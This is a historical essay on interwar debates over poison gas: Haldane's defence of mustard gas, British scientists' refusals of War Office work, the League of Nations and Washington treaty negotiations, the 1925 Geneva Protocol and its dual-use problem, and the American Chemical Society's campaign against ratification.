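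The Cambridge biochemist J. B. S. Haldane (1925) defended chemical warfare in *Callinicus*. (Callinicus was the Syrian who invented Greek fire, an early incendiary weapon.) Haldane had more experience of chemical warfare than most of its critics. He had been severely wounded while serving in the infantry, and in 1915 he had breathed chlorine in a small glass-fronted room at St Omer to test respirators, after which he couldn't run for about a month. He warned readers that he was partly a chemist and so could not be impartial, and later pointed out that people like him would become important if gas warfare returned.

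He assumed there would be more wars until somebody studied their causes scientifically, as doctors had studied epidemics. He therefore asked which weapons were least bad.

Haldane then divided the chemical weapons of the war into four groups:

- Chlorine and phosgene attack the lungs. He thought good respirators had made them almost obsolete.
- Tear gases blind a man for a while. He knew of no case in which one had killed anybody or blinded him for good, and he called them the most humane weapon ever invented.
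- Arsenic smokes cause terrible pain and such misery that some soldiers had to be kept from suicide, but he said the large majority recovered within 48 hours.
- Mustard gas blisters the skin and makes ground dangerous for days.

Haldane based his case mainly on mustard gas. By his count it caused 150,000 casualties in the British army, of whom fewer than 4,000 (one in 40) died and about 700 (one in 200) became permanently unfit. Shells killed one man for every three they put out of action. He concluded that it was absurd for governments to have agreed at the Washington conference of 1921–22 to give up mustard gas while keeping bayonets, shells and incendiary bombs.

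Haldane blamed objections to gas on ignorance and what he called Bayardism, after the Chevalier Bayard, a French knight who treated captured knights with perfect courtesy but had captured musketeers killed. He argued that soldiers were attached to the cruel weapons they already knew. He told a story about a British general who heard in 1915 that mustard gas would disable enormous numbers of men but not kill them, and rejected it because he wanted something that would kill. The story supports Haldane's claim about the gas, but it also suggests that if an army run by such men used it, their aim would not be to spare lives.

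Next he answered the worry that chemists would find something worse. He wrote that most small, volatile molecules were already known, and that the charcoal in a respirator catches the heavy ones whatever they are made of. He thought chemists were unlikely to find a very poisonous vapour that could get through a good mask, and more likely to find a nastier skin irritant. This was a sensible forecast, and charcoal masks do stop the nerve agents that German chemists discovered from 1936 onwards. But he did not foresee that a tiny amount of such a poison could kill through the skin.

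Haldane also predicted that mustard gas would shorten wars. Artillery would soak an area thirty miles long and ten deep, and after two days tanks and masked infantry would advance through the remaining defences at two or three miles a day. He proposed using Black troops under white officers as the infantry, because American army tests had found 80 per cent of Black recruits resistant to blistering but only 20 per cent of white ones. A skin test with a small dose is a poor guide to the effects of spending days on contaminated ground, and Haldane offered no evidence from the field.

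Haldane thought high explosive was a greater danger to cities than gas. In March 1918 the Germans had fired 150,000 mustard gas shells into an area near Cambrai about the size of central London, causing 4,500 casualties and 50 deaths. He guessed that the same bombardment of a London equipped with masks would injure perhaps ten times as many people, whereas 150,000 high-explosive shells would kill tens of thousands. He still wanted the government to consider giving masks to Londoners and training schoolchildren to use them.

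He concluded that if it is right to fight an enemy with a sword, it is right to fight him with mustard gas, and if one is wrong, so is the other. The argument works against someone who objects only to the cruelty of gas, but not against McKenzie, who feared that recognising the weapon would force every country to develop it. Someone could think a gas wound no worse than a bayonet wound and still not want an arms race in gas on top of the one in explosives.

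### The humane-weapon argument in numbers

By Haldane's figures, if shells put 1,200 soldiers out of action, 400 of them would die, or one in three. If mustard gas put the same number out of action, 30 would die and about six more would be left permanently unfit.

Haldane's figure for mustard gas is probably about right. Fitzgerald's numbers imply roughly 149,000 British mustard casualties and 3,900 deaths, which is nearly the same death rate, although both sets of figures may well come from the same army returns. Haldane gave no source for his figure on shells, but even if shells killed only one in five, they would have killed 240 of the 1,200, eight times as many as the gas.

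Late deaths don't close this gap. Haldane wrote that predictions of cancer among men burned by mustard gas had not come true, but he wrote less than eight years after its first use, and cancers caused by chemicals commonly take decades to appear. Mustard gas did turn out to cause cancer. Still, for the gas to cause 400 deaths, another 370 of its 1,170 survivors, almost a third, would have to die of late effects, and nothing suggests a number near that high.

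Masks matter much more. Haldane estimated that the early gas clouds caused at least 20,000 casualties among British troops with poor respirators or none, and that at least a quarter died. At that rate, 1,200 casualties would include 300 deaths, which is not far from the figure for shells. Part of the difference is due to the poisons, since those clouds consisted of chlorine and phosgene. But he also said that all 50 deaths near Cambrai happened because men took their masks off too soon. So his figure of one in 40 applies to trained soldiers with good equipment. It is a poor guide to the death rate among Russian conscripts in 1915, or among civilians, especially small children, who have not been trained to wear masks, and it is an even worse guide to colonial wars. According to Scientists for Global Responsibility, Churchill suggested using chemical agents against a revolt in Iraq in 1920,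 when the British manual of military law held that the rules of war did not protect "uncivilized States and tribes". It is not known whether British forces used gas there.

A worse problem would remain even if every figure were accurate. Gas's low death rate per casualty makes a war less deadly only if gas replaces shells or ends the fighting sooner. If an army keeps firing its shells and adds gas, and each puts 1,200 men out of action, there are 2,400 casualties and 430 deaths. The death rate falls from 33 per cent to 18 per cent, but 30 more men die than with shells alone.

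Haldane claimed that gas would end the fighting sooner, but in his own battle plan the tanks advance behind "the usual barrage of high explosive shells". He also wanted gas to tire out the defenders by keeping them in their masks, which would make them easier targets for other weapons. His figures support the claim that a masked soldier was much more likely to survive mustard gas than a shell, but not the claim that armies with gas will kill fewer people. The American Chemical Society relied on the same kind of statistics when it lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty banning the use of gas.

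### What the refusals achieved

British scientists went on condemning gas, at least in public. In September 1921 the chemist Sir Edward Thorpe discussed it in his presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He said the association would oppose the "continued degradation of science", according to the Auckland Star's *Horrors of War* (1921). But the Manawatu Times (1921) also quoted him as saying that once Germany had begun, "reprisals became inevitable", so a member of the War Office committee could have agreed with the whole speech.

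The War Office clearly found the people it wanted for the committee. By December 1926 the committee had 25 regular and over 90 associate members, according to a minister in Hansard (1926), compared with the sixty-odd names of 1920. Only 12 of the associates had connections with the chemical industry. The committee might have grown even faster without the letters in Nature.

In the early 1930s the same body was called the chemical defence committee. On 11 May 1932 the MP Rhys Davies asked whether the government was subsidising poison gas experiments at universities. Duff Cooper, the financial secretary to the War Office, replied that the army was paying "certain scientists" at Oxford, Cambridge and London for experiments on chemical defence (Hansard, 1932). Oxford was Soddy's university, and Boycott's college belonged to the University of London.

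Calling the work "defence" was partly a matter of wording, since testing masks still required poison. In Hansard's *Chemical defence*, another MP asked Cooper who made the poison. Cooper answered "the chemical industry" and, when pressed, said he meant the industry in this country. He also said that many scientists outside the committee advised it, and that the War Office had paid a total of £7 11s. 1d. for this advice in 1931. In 1934 it paid £3, according to Hansard (1935).

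Those sums covered only fees for outside advice, and the university experiments presumably cost much more. But a share of three pounds was too little to be anyone's reason for advising the army on poison gas. These scientists helped because they thought it right, found it interesting, or saw no reason to refuse. In 1920 Nature had complained that the army wanted scientists to work for little more than expenses, and many evidently did.

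Soddy doesn't seem to have suffered much for his stand either. He received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for 1921, so the profession honoured both a man who had refused gas work and men, such as Haber, who had done it. He did lose his standing later, but Cruickshank connects this with his theories of monetary reform. That neither refusing nor joining did a scientist much harm suggests that British scientists had no firm shared expectation about gas research in peacetime. Soddy had objected to this arrangement, which left the choice to each scientist.

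### The Cambridge Scientists' Anti-War Group

In the 1930s some younger scientists took a different approach from Soddy's. The Cambridge Scientists' Anti-War Group, whose best-known member was the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, used its members' training to check the government's advice on air raids. The government said a family could seal a room against gas. The group sealed ordinary rooms as instructed, measured how fast gas leaked, and reported in 1937 that these rooms gave far less protection than the public had been led to expect. Haldane had assured his readers in 1925 that a shut room on an upper floor would be nearly gas-proof.

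A leak test is severe, because the wind may carry a gas cloud away before much of it gets indoors. But the group had published its methods, so critics could argue about its assumptions. They could not do that with the secret work at Porton Down, the army's experimental station. The group was also doing defensive research, but openly and for civilians. Its work did not settle whether scientists should work for the military. When war with Germany came in 1939, Bernal went to work for the government, studying the effects of bombs.

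## The campaign for a ban, 1918 to 1925

When Soddy, Boycott and McKenzie refused to help the War Office in 1920, other people, few of them chemists, were already trying to outlaw gas by treaty. They partly succeeded in June 1925, when governments agreed in the Geneva Protocol not to use chemical or bacteriological weapons in war.

### The Red Cross appeal

The International Committee of the Red Cross issued its appeal against poison gas on 8 February 1918, almost three years after Ypres. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), a history based largely on the League of Nations archives, describes gas as routine by then. Front-line soldiers thought of it as one nuisance among many, like rain, rats and snipers. Battlefield commanders could order gas shells on their own authority, and good masks prevented the worst injuries.

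Both sides suspected the committee of bias. A halt would have suited whichever army expected to fall behind in gas, so each side could think the appeal served its enemy. In 1919 Staudinger complained that nobody had listened, and he was mostly right.

### Versailles: a ban for Germany only

Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, forbade Germany to make or import poison gas, but the victors kept their own. Article 172 gave the German government three months to tell the victors how it had made its explosives and poisons.

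Some of their motives were commercial. In April 1919 the British had proposed that Germany hand over details of every chemical process that had produced or could produce war materials, including plant drawings and research reports. German firms used the same processes to make dyes and medicines, in which they had a near monopoly, so the proposal would have revealed their trade secrets to competitors. President Woodrow Wilson suspected a commercial motive and objected. The Chemical Foundation, an American industry body, lobbied him in the name of national defence, although the leading American manufacturers had shown little interest in making gas during the war. The negotiators also dropped a proposed right to inspect German plants, which left the Allies unable to check whether Germany had disclosed everything.

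Article 171 still mattered later because it described the use of gas as "being prohibited", as if a general ban already existed. The arguments over the Hague rules had made that doubtful, but diplomats reused the wording in 1922 and 1925. The treaty also presented German disarmament as a first step towards limiting "the armaments of all nations", so smaller countries could ask why the rule on gas applied only to the losers.

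### What the League's officers reported in 1920

The League of Nations began work in January 1920. The great powers dominated its Council, while every member had one vote in its Assembly. In July Britain asked the Council to consider poison gas, and the Council consulted its permanent commission of army, navy and air officers.

The officers answered in October that gas was "a fundamentally cruel method" of war, but no crueller than some others in common use, provided armies used it only against combatants. Using it against civilians would be "barbarous and inexcusable". They thought a ban on peacetime manufacture would not stop anyone from using gas in war, and they ruled out any ban on laboratory research.

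The officers' claim was weaker than Haber's or Haldane's, since they did not call gas humane. It also depended entirely on keeping gas away from civilians, and the commission's president told the Council that gas could not be "limited to any well defined area". If he was right, gas fired at soldiers would also reach civilians, which the officers had called inexcusable. But he concluded that countries should keep studying gas to protect themselves.

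The League's Council condemned gas anyway, after the French representative pointed out that it could hardly stay silent when the press knew the subject was on the agenda. A few weeks later, Lloyd George told the Commons that Britain was waiting to hear from the League. By then, the League's military advisers had already given an opinion that suited the War Office well.

Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician who had helped design the League, pointed out the contradiction in 1921. He suggested asking the world's scientists to publish their discoveries about poison gas, reasoning that no country could count on surprise if every country knew about the same gases. The Assembly took up the idea, but the League's committee of eminent scholars replied the next year that it knew of no way to get scientists to publish, and the League dropped the plan.

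Cecil's idea had an obvious flaw, since publication would also have shown more countries how to make gas. The scholars' reply supported Soddy's complaint that scientists were poorly organised. A chemist on the War Office committee who published alone would have broken the Official Secrets Act.

### Washington, 1922

The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan met in Washington in November 1921 to limit their navies, and they referred gas to a small expert subcommittee that kept no minutes. In a memorandum of 6 January 1922, the experts came close to legalising the weapon. They argued that:

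- no country could risk a promise that an unscrupulous enemy might break;
- high explosives also give off poisonous fumes, so after the first battle each side would accuse the other of using gas;
- nobody could supervise research;
- some war gases had too many peacetime uses for governments to restrict their manufacture.

The members thought the only practical limit was to forbid gas attacks on cities. The American, British and French members, who knew the most about gas, were also the most certain that it was a weapon like any other.

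The point about explosives was weak, because a doctor would not mistake mustard gas blisters for the effect of shell fumes. The first argument was stronger, but it was against giving up gas, not against banning its use, since a country could promise not to use gas first and still keep masks, stocks and a research station.

The American delegation overruled its own experts. An advisory committee that President Warren Harding had appointed to represent prominent national organisations called gas warfare "a cruel, unfair, and improper use of science". According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the General Board of the US Navy also wanted a ban, because it feared gas would become efficient enough to endanger civilisation. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, then drew on Article 171 to draft a ban, and the other delegations accepted it the next day. His draft became Article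 V of a treaty on submarines and gas, in which the five powers agreed not to use gas against one another and invited all other "civilized nations" to join.

France disliked the treaty's submarine clauses and never ratified it, so the ban on gas never took effect. The Canadian delegate, Sir Robert Borden, had not expected much from the ban. He thought even peaceful countries would have to keep studying gas in case somebody attacked them with it.

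Ministers could still cite Article V. When an MP asked in May 1924 whether Britain had made or received any proposals to prevent gas warfare, J. R. Clynes, answering for the government, mentioned the article and a League report that nobody had yet seen, according to Hansard (1924).

### The scientists' report on future gas warfare

Cecil had proposed that report in 1922, after his first plan failed. This time he wanted scientists to explain what new weapons would do, without saying how to make them. He and three military officers wrote to eight chemists and five bacteriologists, and four of each replied. The chemists who replied included André Mayer of the Collège de France and J. Enrique Zanetti of Columbia University, who had both worked on gas during the war.

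The League had the report by the summer of 1924. The experts thought it possible but unlikely that anyone would discover poisons that acted on the body in new ways. Nerve agents were discovered only twelve years later. One expert thought a mass air attack on cities was plausible, but he expected the attacker to use explosives and incendiaries as well as gas. The experts warned that nobody had worked out how to protect civilians, and that a hostile neighbour could develop a poison in secret, make it in ordinary chemical works and attack without warning. They were less worried about germs, because an army could not aim or stop an epidemic.

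Newspaper and magazine readers got a more frightening version. Time's *Horrible Prospects* described more than 1,000 possible gases, including a painless one that acted on the heart, and attacks that might practically annihilate a country. It also said that air defences and the limited loads of aircraft would make such attacks difficult. Zanders's summary of the report is still much calmer, so the magazine probably picked out or exaggerated the most alarming parts.

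Supporters of a ban and supporters of preparation for gas warfare both cited the danger to cities, and neither gained anything by telling people that an attack might fail. Cecil had used the danger since 1921 to argue that gas was the League's business. In June 1924, the Timaru Herald's *Chemistry in War* printed a call for gas drills in schools, newspaper and cinema campaigns, and masks for selected groups in peacetime. Air strategists such as Giulio Douhet in Italy and Billy Mitchell in the United States wanted their own air forces to have gas bombs. The warning about a neighbour's chemical industry could support either a ban or a subsidy for the dye works at home.

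It also divided the opponents of gas. Some wanted to prepare civilians and help victims, while others thought handing out masks meant accepting gas warfare.

The Assembly asked the Council to publish the report if the Council thought this desirable. The Council replied in September 1924 that the Assembly's resolution was the best publicity. Zanders knows of no government that published the report, but a Swiss chemist printed it in German.

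### Gertrud Woker and the women's campaign

Gertrud Woker ran a laboratory for physical-chemical biology at the University of Bern, though she did not receive the title of professor until 1933. In 1924 she and the Swedish chemist Naima Sahlbom attended a conference of the American Chemical Society (ACS) and watched a gas demonstration at a US arsenal, where the wind shifted and blew tear gas at them. Woker later described her horror in *The Next War, A War of Poison Gas*.

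The same year, the two women and Ester Akesson-Beskow founded the International Committee Against Scientific Warfare at the Washington congress of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The League was a pacifist organisation that had grown out of a wartime women's congress at The Hague. *How Did the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom Campaign against Chemical Warfare?* (Sobek, 2001) traces its history.

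The committee tried to reach both the public and scientists, but had much more success with the public, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom's *Report on the Work of the Committee Against Scientific Warfare* (1925). The German section distributed 100,000 copies of the pamphlet "A Hell of Poison and Fire", with a drawing by Käthe Kollwitz. Frida Perlen spoke at large meetings in the industrial towns of the Ruhr, where she found great interest, especially among workers, and the "greatest ignorance" of what a future war would involve. Woker's book on the coming gas war included her translation of the League experts' report.

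Scientists were harder to persuade. The committee sent an appeal to universities, academies and technical schools, but few people signed it. In Prague, the medical faculty of the German University and more than 20 professors at the German polytechnic signed, but the university's science faculty refused. The Swedish section wrote to faculties, scientific societies, many professors and about 100 physicians, and hardly anyone answered. German scientists would not sign until they were sure that colleagues in the Entente countries would too. The French physicist Paul Langevin wrote his own appeal and tried to get his colleagues to sign it.

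The committee thought the appeal would have done better if Woker and Sahlbom had signed it, as planned. But some people objected on principle. Soddy was willing to fight against war, but not against one particular branch of it. Fridtjof Nansen, the Norwegian explorer and League refugee commissioner, said that nobody could protest against the misuse of science in war as long as war itself was legal.

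Staudinger took much the same view in 1925, and according to Sobek so did many members of the Women's International League. The position is respectable, but by Nansen's reasoning, governments should not have agreed to protect wounded soldiers or prisoners either until they had abolished war. Because of this view, some of the best-known scientific critics of gas also gave no help to the campaign against it.

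Sobek credits the women with influencing public opinion and notes that the Protocol coincided with their work. The women can't have had much influence on its content, because Root had drafted the essential words in 1922, two years before Woker's committee existed. But they did bring the experts' findings to a large public after the League's Council had declined to do so.

### Geneva, 1925: why the trade ban failed

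The women's report is dated 4 May 1925, the same day that delegates from 44 countries met in Geneva to write a convention on the arms trade. Theodore Burton, the congressman who led the American delegation, proposed a ban on exporting gases intended for war. He saw two difficulties himself. Someone would have to distinguish war gases from industrial chemicals, and countries that made gas would keep it while the others could no longer buy any.

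The conference's military committee could not find such a line. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) quotes the speech in which the committee's rapporteur, the Italian general Alberto de Marinis, explained why. He relied on the scientists the League had consulted. Mayer had said that most of the poisons were common materials, and that making them differed very little from making pharmaceuticals. Zanetti had said that factories could switch to war gases "almost overnight". The French delegate, Colonel Édouard Réquin, concluded that governments might at best ban the export of certain gas-filled shells, but could never ban the export of the chemicals.

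Arms Control Law calls this the discovery of the dual-use dilemma. Staudinger, the War Office and the Washington experts had made the same observation earlier, but they had not needed to write a rule based on it. The delegates in Geneva did need to, and they found that any rule strict enough to stop the trade in gas would also stop the trade in ordinary chemicals.

States without a chemical industry had a separate objection. The Turkish delegate, Colonel Tevfik, said that a country with one would always have the advantage in war, so other countries would have to import gas. Many governments at the time feared a neighbour's monopoly on gas more than its spread to many countries, and some favoured selling the technology to weaker states. A trade ban would have left those states to go without gas or build their own factories, so it might well have increased the number of countries making gas.

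Hungary, whose peace treaty barred it from possessing gas, wanted to exempt masks from any trade ban and make all discoveries about protection public. Réquin answered that rules about protection would weaken the ban by implying that somebody might break it.

De Marinis argued for a universal promise not to use gas, which would apply equally to producers and non-producers. It would also avoid the dual-use problem by banning only the use of chemicals as weapons, so dye makers could keep using phosgene even though armies could not fire it.

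The committee wanted to leave this to a later conference, partly because the Soviet Union had stayed away. Zanders, in a shorter chapter also called *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes how the plan changed on 5 June. The Swiss delegate, Colonel Lohner, wanted the conference to state that international law already prohibited gas. Burton then proposed turning Article V of the Washington treaty into a separate document that any country could sign. The first draft left out germ weapons, so the Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski gave a long speech about epidemics that no army could contain. The delegates added germ weapons to the draft and signed the Protocol on 17 June.

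### What the Protocol says and what it leaves out

The Protocol is barely a page long. Its parties accept a ban on using "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar liquids, materials and devices in war. They extend the ban to bacteriological methods and "agree to be bound as between themselves". The Protocol does not forbid countries to develop, make or store these weapons, and it provides for no inspections, penalties or body to investigate violations.

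The words "as between themselves" made the Protocol a contract. Under the official text printed by the League of Nations, a country was bound from the day it deposited its ratification, and only towards countries that had also ratified. It had no obligation under the Protocol to rebels in a colony. If another party broke the contract, the victim could retaliate with gas.

Many governments spelled this out in formal reservations when they joined. France, the first signatory to ratify, made such a reservation in 1926. Under the usual wording, the Protocol stopped binding a country towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, had violated it. In a war between two alliances, one gas attack by the smallest member of one alliance could therefore free the other side to use gas against every member of that alliance.

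In practice the Protocol was a promise not to use gas first, so countries could still prepare for gas warfare. A country that relies on the threat of retaliation needs stocks of gas and chemists to improve them. The War Office committee could keep adding members without violating the treaty Britain had signed.

Thirty-eight countries eventually signed the Protocol, including the United States, which had proposed the text. The US Senate did not ratify it for another fifty years, although the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom tried to rally public support for it with *Can We Outlaw Poison Gas?* (1927).

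Later League committees handled dual use better by defining a chemical weapon according to the purpose for which someone makes or keeps a substance. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 still relies on this idea, which took time to win acceptance. According to the United Press Association, a committee of chemists and officers from ten countries said in January 1933 that the difficulties of banning chemical warfare were "practically insurmountable" and that nobody could hinder chemical research.

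### Who drove the ban

Military and technical advisers opposed a ban in 1920 and 1922, and politicians overruled them both times. But some military men supported a ban. The US Navy's board wanted one, de Marinis made the best case for it at Geneva, and Sosnkowski widened the ban's scope. Chance also played a part. Zanders points out that the 1925 conference would not have taken place if the United States had ratified an arms trade convention signed in 1919.

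Politicians said they were following public opinion. The Council condemned gas in 1920 because the press was watching, and Root told the Washington conference that "the public opinion of the world can punish". This is good evidence that politicians believed voters hated gas, but weaker evidence that voters did. Zanders thinks hostility to gas was less widespread than later writers assumed, and that peace movements mostly protested against war as a whole. The politicians' belief was enough to get a treaty signed, but not enough to make them give up their stocks of gas.

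Diplomats and politicians, who were moved by public opinion or used it as an excuse, deserve most of the credit for the ban. Chemists contributed mainly as expert witnesses. Their evidence about dual use helped to defeat the trade ban and left a ban on use as the only proposal that most delegates could accept. Although the ACS fought it, the ban on use also happened to suit chemists, since it restricted what generals could do in war and left laboratories, factories and research contracts alone.

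## The United States: the American Chemical Society against the Geneva Protocol

On 3 August 1925, less than seven weeks after American delegates signed the Geneva Protocol, the American Chemical Society (ACS) resolved to oppose it. The ACS was the largest chemical society in the country, and many of its members had worked on American war gases. It was joining a campaign that an army officer had begun in 1919 to save his branch of the service.

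### Amos Fries and the survival of the Chemical Warfare Service

When the war ended, the Chemical Warfare Service (CWS) was making 30 tons of mustard gas a day at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, and it had no obvious future. Peyton March, the army's chief of staff, thought gas warfare was savage and worried especially about its effects on noncombatants. Congress was looking for savings. Other technical branches had skills in communication or transport that were useful in peacetime, but chemicals designed to kill people had no obvious civilian use. *As Is Proper in Republican Form of Government* (Faith, 2010) describes how the service's officers responded to these threats.

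General Amos Fries had led the CWS in France. In the late summer of 1919, the year before he became its chief, he gathered a few former gas officers to organise and pay for publicity. William Chadbourne founded an association of CWS veterans to lobby congressmen. Charles Richardson, who worked for a coal products company, used his contacts in the chemical industry, and a publisher named Richmond Mayo-Smith planned the campaign. Fries told Richardson that in a republic every cause depends in the end on its appeal to "the average man". The group wrote for newspapers, trade journals and their own weekly, *Chemical Warfare*.

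Congress made the CWS permanent in 1920. By then Fries's group had spent less than a year trying to persuade the public, so the lobbying of congressmen probably mattered more than the articles. The CWS also had to persuade the rest of the army. Its officers said they had to "go out and sell gas to the Army", according to University of Illinois Press' *Q&A with Behind the Gas Mask author Thomas Faith*, and planners began to include chemical weapons in war plans only in the mid-1920s.

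### Insecticide, bank vaults and the president's cold

Fries believed people disliked gas partly because it had no peacetime uses, so his staff looked for some. Insecticides were their greatest success, although in 1921 the Department of Agriculture publicly refused to support the experiments. The staff failed to break up crow roosts with war gas or to make a poisonous paint that kept barnacles off boats. After a mustard gas device drove three robbers out of a bank in Utica, Michigan, Fries predicted that gas would commonly protect safes within five years, but the Post Office promised only "careful consideration".

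The Chemical Warfare Service also tested chlorine as a medical treatment. Doctors at Edgewood noticed that workers in the chlorine plant had caught less influenza than other people at the arsenal. They put patients with colds, bronchitis and whooping cough in a chamber with a little chlorine, and reported in 1924 that it cured them. That May, President Calvin Coolidge sat in such a chamber for 45 minutes, returned on each of the next two days, and announced that his cold was gone. The service then treated 23 senators, 146 members of the House and about 1,000 of their staff, relatives and friends. Fries admitted that nobody had kept accurate records but said that most of these patients were cured.

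Colds go away by themselves, so the doctors needed an untreated group to tell whether chlorine helped. In 1925, the University of Minnesota made that comparison and found that patients recovered equally fast with or without chlorine.

Tear gas was more successful. In 1919 the War Department forbade the CWS to supply it to police or soldiers for use on American crowds, but the department relented in late 1921. That year Nevada authorised execution by lethal gas, and in February 1924 it executed Gee Jon by this method. The state's supreme court had rejected his appeal, reasoning that people recoiled from gas only because of the war and that science could make it painless. Faith thinks the CWS's work and its talk of humane gas supplied the means and the justification for gas execution, though he doesn't credit the CWS with the law itself.

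Fries also attacked his opponents. In December 1922 Lucia Maxwell, a CWS librarian, began a chart of a supposed network of women's organisations promoting Marxism. Fries had it copied and sent to military and civilian agencies, and newspapers reprinted it. The "spider web chart" included the National League of Women Voters, the American Home Economics Association and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which later campaigned for the Protocol. The first version also named the Daughters of the American Revolution, a firmly anticommunist society whose publicity chairman was Fries's wife. Early published versions had a blank space where the society's name had been.

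The organisations protested and could easily refute the charge, but the chart kept reappearing for the rest of the decade. By the time the ACS complained in 1925 that pacifists were undermining national defence, its members had been hearing the same complaint from the CWS for years.

### The chemists' ties to the service

At least 500 of the ACS's roughly 15,000 members had served in the wartime CWS. That was only about one in thirty, but several leading members had closer ties to gas than the average member. Charles Parsons, the society's executive secretary, had been chief chemist of the Bureau of Mines, the agency that started the American gas programme. In 1918 he called war an incentive to "marvelous chemical development". Edgar Fahs Smith, a former ACS president, had chaired the expert subcommittee that came close to legalising gas at the Washington conference.

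The two institutions also shared staff with the rest of American science. The title page of *Chemical Warfare*, a textbook by Fries and Clarence West, lists West as both a reserve major in the Chemical Warfare Service and a member of the National Research Council, which had organised civilian scientists for the war.

Chemists had good reason to feel grateful. Before 1917 few Americans thought chemistry mattered to national survival. The war gave chemists large laboratories, military rank and public attention, and afterwards the CWS was the only branch of the army whose whole purpose depended on them. If Americans decided that gas was barbarous, they might also think less of the people who had made it.

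### The Los Angeles resolution

The Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925), a cable report printed in New Zealand, said that over a thousand members at the annual session in Los Angeles adopted resolutions calling the ban a menace to humanity and to the safety of the United States. But in a letter to Senator William Fulbright, the American Chemical Society (1973) attributed the resolution to its Council, the society's governing body. The letter is better evidence on this point because the society was describing its own procedure, and a short cable could easily confuse a meeting with its council. So the resolution shows what the society's leaders wanted, but not what most chemists thought. The Grey River Argus printed nearly the same cable under the disapproving headline *Lust for Blood* (1925).

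**Gas is effective.** By Faith's figures, gas caused about 70,000 of the American army's roughly 200,000 casualties, a higher share than in any other army. It was clearly a serious weapon. But many of those soldiers were poorly trained in gas discipline, and the same figure could support a treaty that might spare American soldiers from gas in the next war.

A weapon that causes many casualties does not necessarily help the side that has it once the enemy has it too. In *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, the Harvard biologist Meselson (1969) argued that chemical weapons make fighting between two well-equipped armies much more complicated without giving either a major advantage. He was writing about nerve agents, but soldiers on both sides already had to fight in masks in 1918. An effective gas would help most against an enemy without masks, and the society's claim that gas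 is humane is weakest in that case.

The society said that a ban would mean giving up humane methods and returning to the old butchery. Fries had supplied the reasoning in October 1919, when he measured a weapon's humanity by the percentage of the people it injures who die. On that definition gas was very humane, since fewer than two in every hundred American gas casualties died.

Fries's definition leaves out pain. In a 1922 letter to the New York Times, Major A. Reid Moir asked whether it was humane for a man to lie in agony and cough up his life with lungs eaten away by vapour. He thought gas was "not far from 'hellish'". The definition also leaves out who gets hurt. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom conceded that being gassed was not necessarily worse than being shot, but objected that armies would use gas on far more people, including the most helpless.

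Faith also found that in February 1918 Fries had signed a summary of British interviews with German prisoners about the previous year's gas attacks. According to the prisoners, a quarter or more of the German casualties in some of these attacks had died. Their accounts may overstate the deaths, since the British may have liked hearing that their gas worked. But hospital records understate them because they leave out men who died before reaching a hospital. Fries knew of evidence that gas could be far deadlier than the American figures implied, yet he kept using the low figures as if they were conclusive.

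He was also inconsistent about mercy. The masthead of the service's magazine, Chemical Warfare Bulletin (1925), carried his motto that science makes for permanent peace "by making war intolerable". Someone could believe both that gas is merciful to soldiers and that it will frighten nations out of fighting, but each claim weakens the case for the other.

The American Chemical Society argued that the Protocol went no further than the Washington treaty, so ratifying it now would only hamper scientific research for national defence. It added that such research was opposed by pacifists and "economists", by which it presumably meant people who wanted to cut the army's budget.

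The Protocol banned only the use of gas, so the argument that ratification would prevent the country from preparing for gas warfare was wrong about the treaty. It was stronger as a prediction of how Congress would behave. The Chemical Warfare Service (CWS) told senators that ratification would "stultify if not preclude" readiness for gas warfare. Frederick Brown, in his 1968 history of restraint in chemical warfare, agreed that it would have been very hard to spend scarce money on a weapon the country had promised not to use.

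Even with no treaty in force for the United States, the Chemical Warfare Service had little money. Its budget averaged about $1.2 million a year in the late 1920s and early 1930s, and was $800,000 in 1934. Defeating the Protocol may have prevented deeper cuts, but it did not bring the research boom that chemists might have hoped for.

When the American Chemical Society lobbied senators against the Geneva Protocol in 1926, it told them that "all history shows that any effective weapon available will be used". The Chemical Warfare Bulletin, the magazine of the Chemical Warfare Service, had been making the same case. In July 1925 it noted that the Hague rules had not stopped the Germans and that an unscrupulous nation could break the Washington treaty too. That December it said that the American lead in promoting such treaties should put the country on its guard.

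This is a good reason to keep masks, and perhaps gas, but a poor reason to reject the Protocol, which allowed both. If promises about gas were worthless, ratifying one more could hardly have been a menace to national safety. The argument works only if the United States would have kept its word too scrupulously and disarmed itself while others cheated. Chemists were in effect predicting how Congress and the army would react to a treaty, and they had no special knowledge of that.

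The historical claim was also too strong. Germany, Britain and the United States all had gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. The chemists of 1925 could not have known this, but they were generalising from only one big war with modern gas.

Supporters of the treaty exaggerated too. The Women's International League said that gas was useful only for attack, so the United States could renounce it without weakening its self-defence. But Meselson, who also wanted the United States to ratify, thought the threat of retaliation had helped keep gas out of the Second World War.

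### Eighteen months in the Senate

The Washington treaty had met little opposition in the Senate. The five powers signed it on 6 February 1922, and the Senate approved it on 29 March by 72 votes to 0, with 24 senators not voting. Opponents had had about seven weeks to organise, and the only senator to speak against it was James Wadsworth of New York, who chaired the Committee on Military Affairs. Within months, Senator William Borah of Idaho complained that its backers had rushed the conference's treaties through, and that the government was undermining them by discussing gas warfare with other powers.

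Coolidge's administration seems to have expected the same result in 1926, but the Protocol was delayed from the start. When delegates signed it on 17 June 1925, Congress was out of session and would not meet until December. Coolidge sent the treaty to the Senate in January 1926, while senators were busy with a long quarrel over joining the World Court. Borah, who now chaired the Committee on Foreign Relations and managed the treaty in the Senate, reported it out of committee only on 26 June, a week before the summer adjournment. The debate opened on 9 December, almost eighteen months after the signing. Lobbyists could keep working throughout that period, though the Senate was out of session for most of it.

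The ACS had declared its opposition five months before the Senate received the text. In early 1926 Edgar Fahs Smith lobbied President Coolidge against the treaty, and the society lobbied every senator. Coolidge had tried the Chemical Warfare Service's chlorine cure two years earlier, although there is no sign that the treatment influenced him. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg met the society's representatives in November, too late to do much, and found no compromise.

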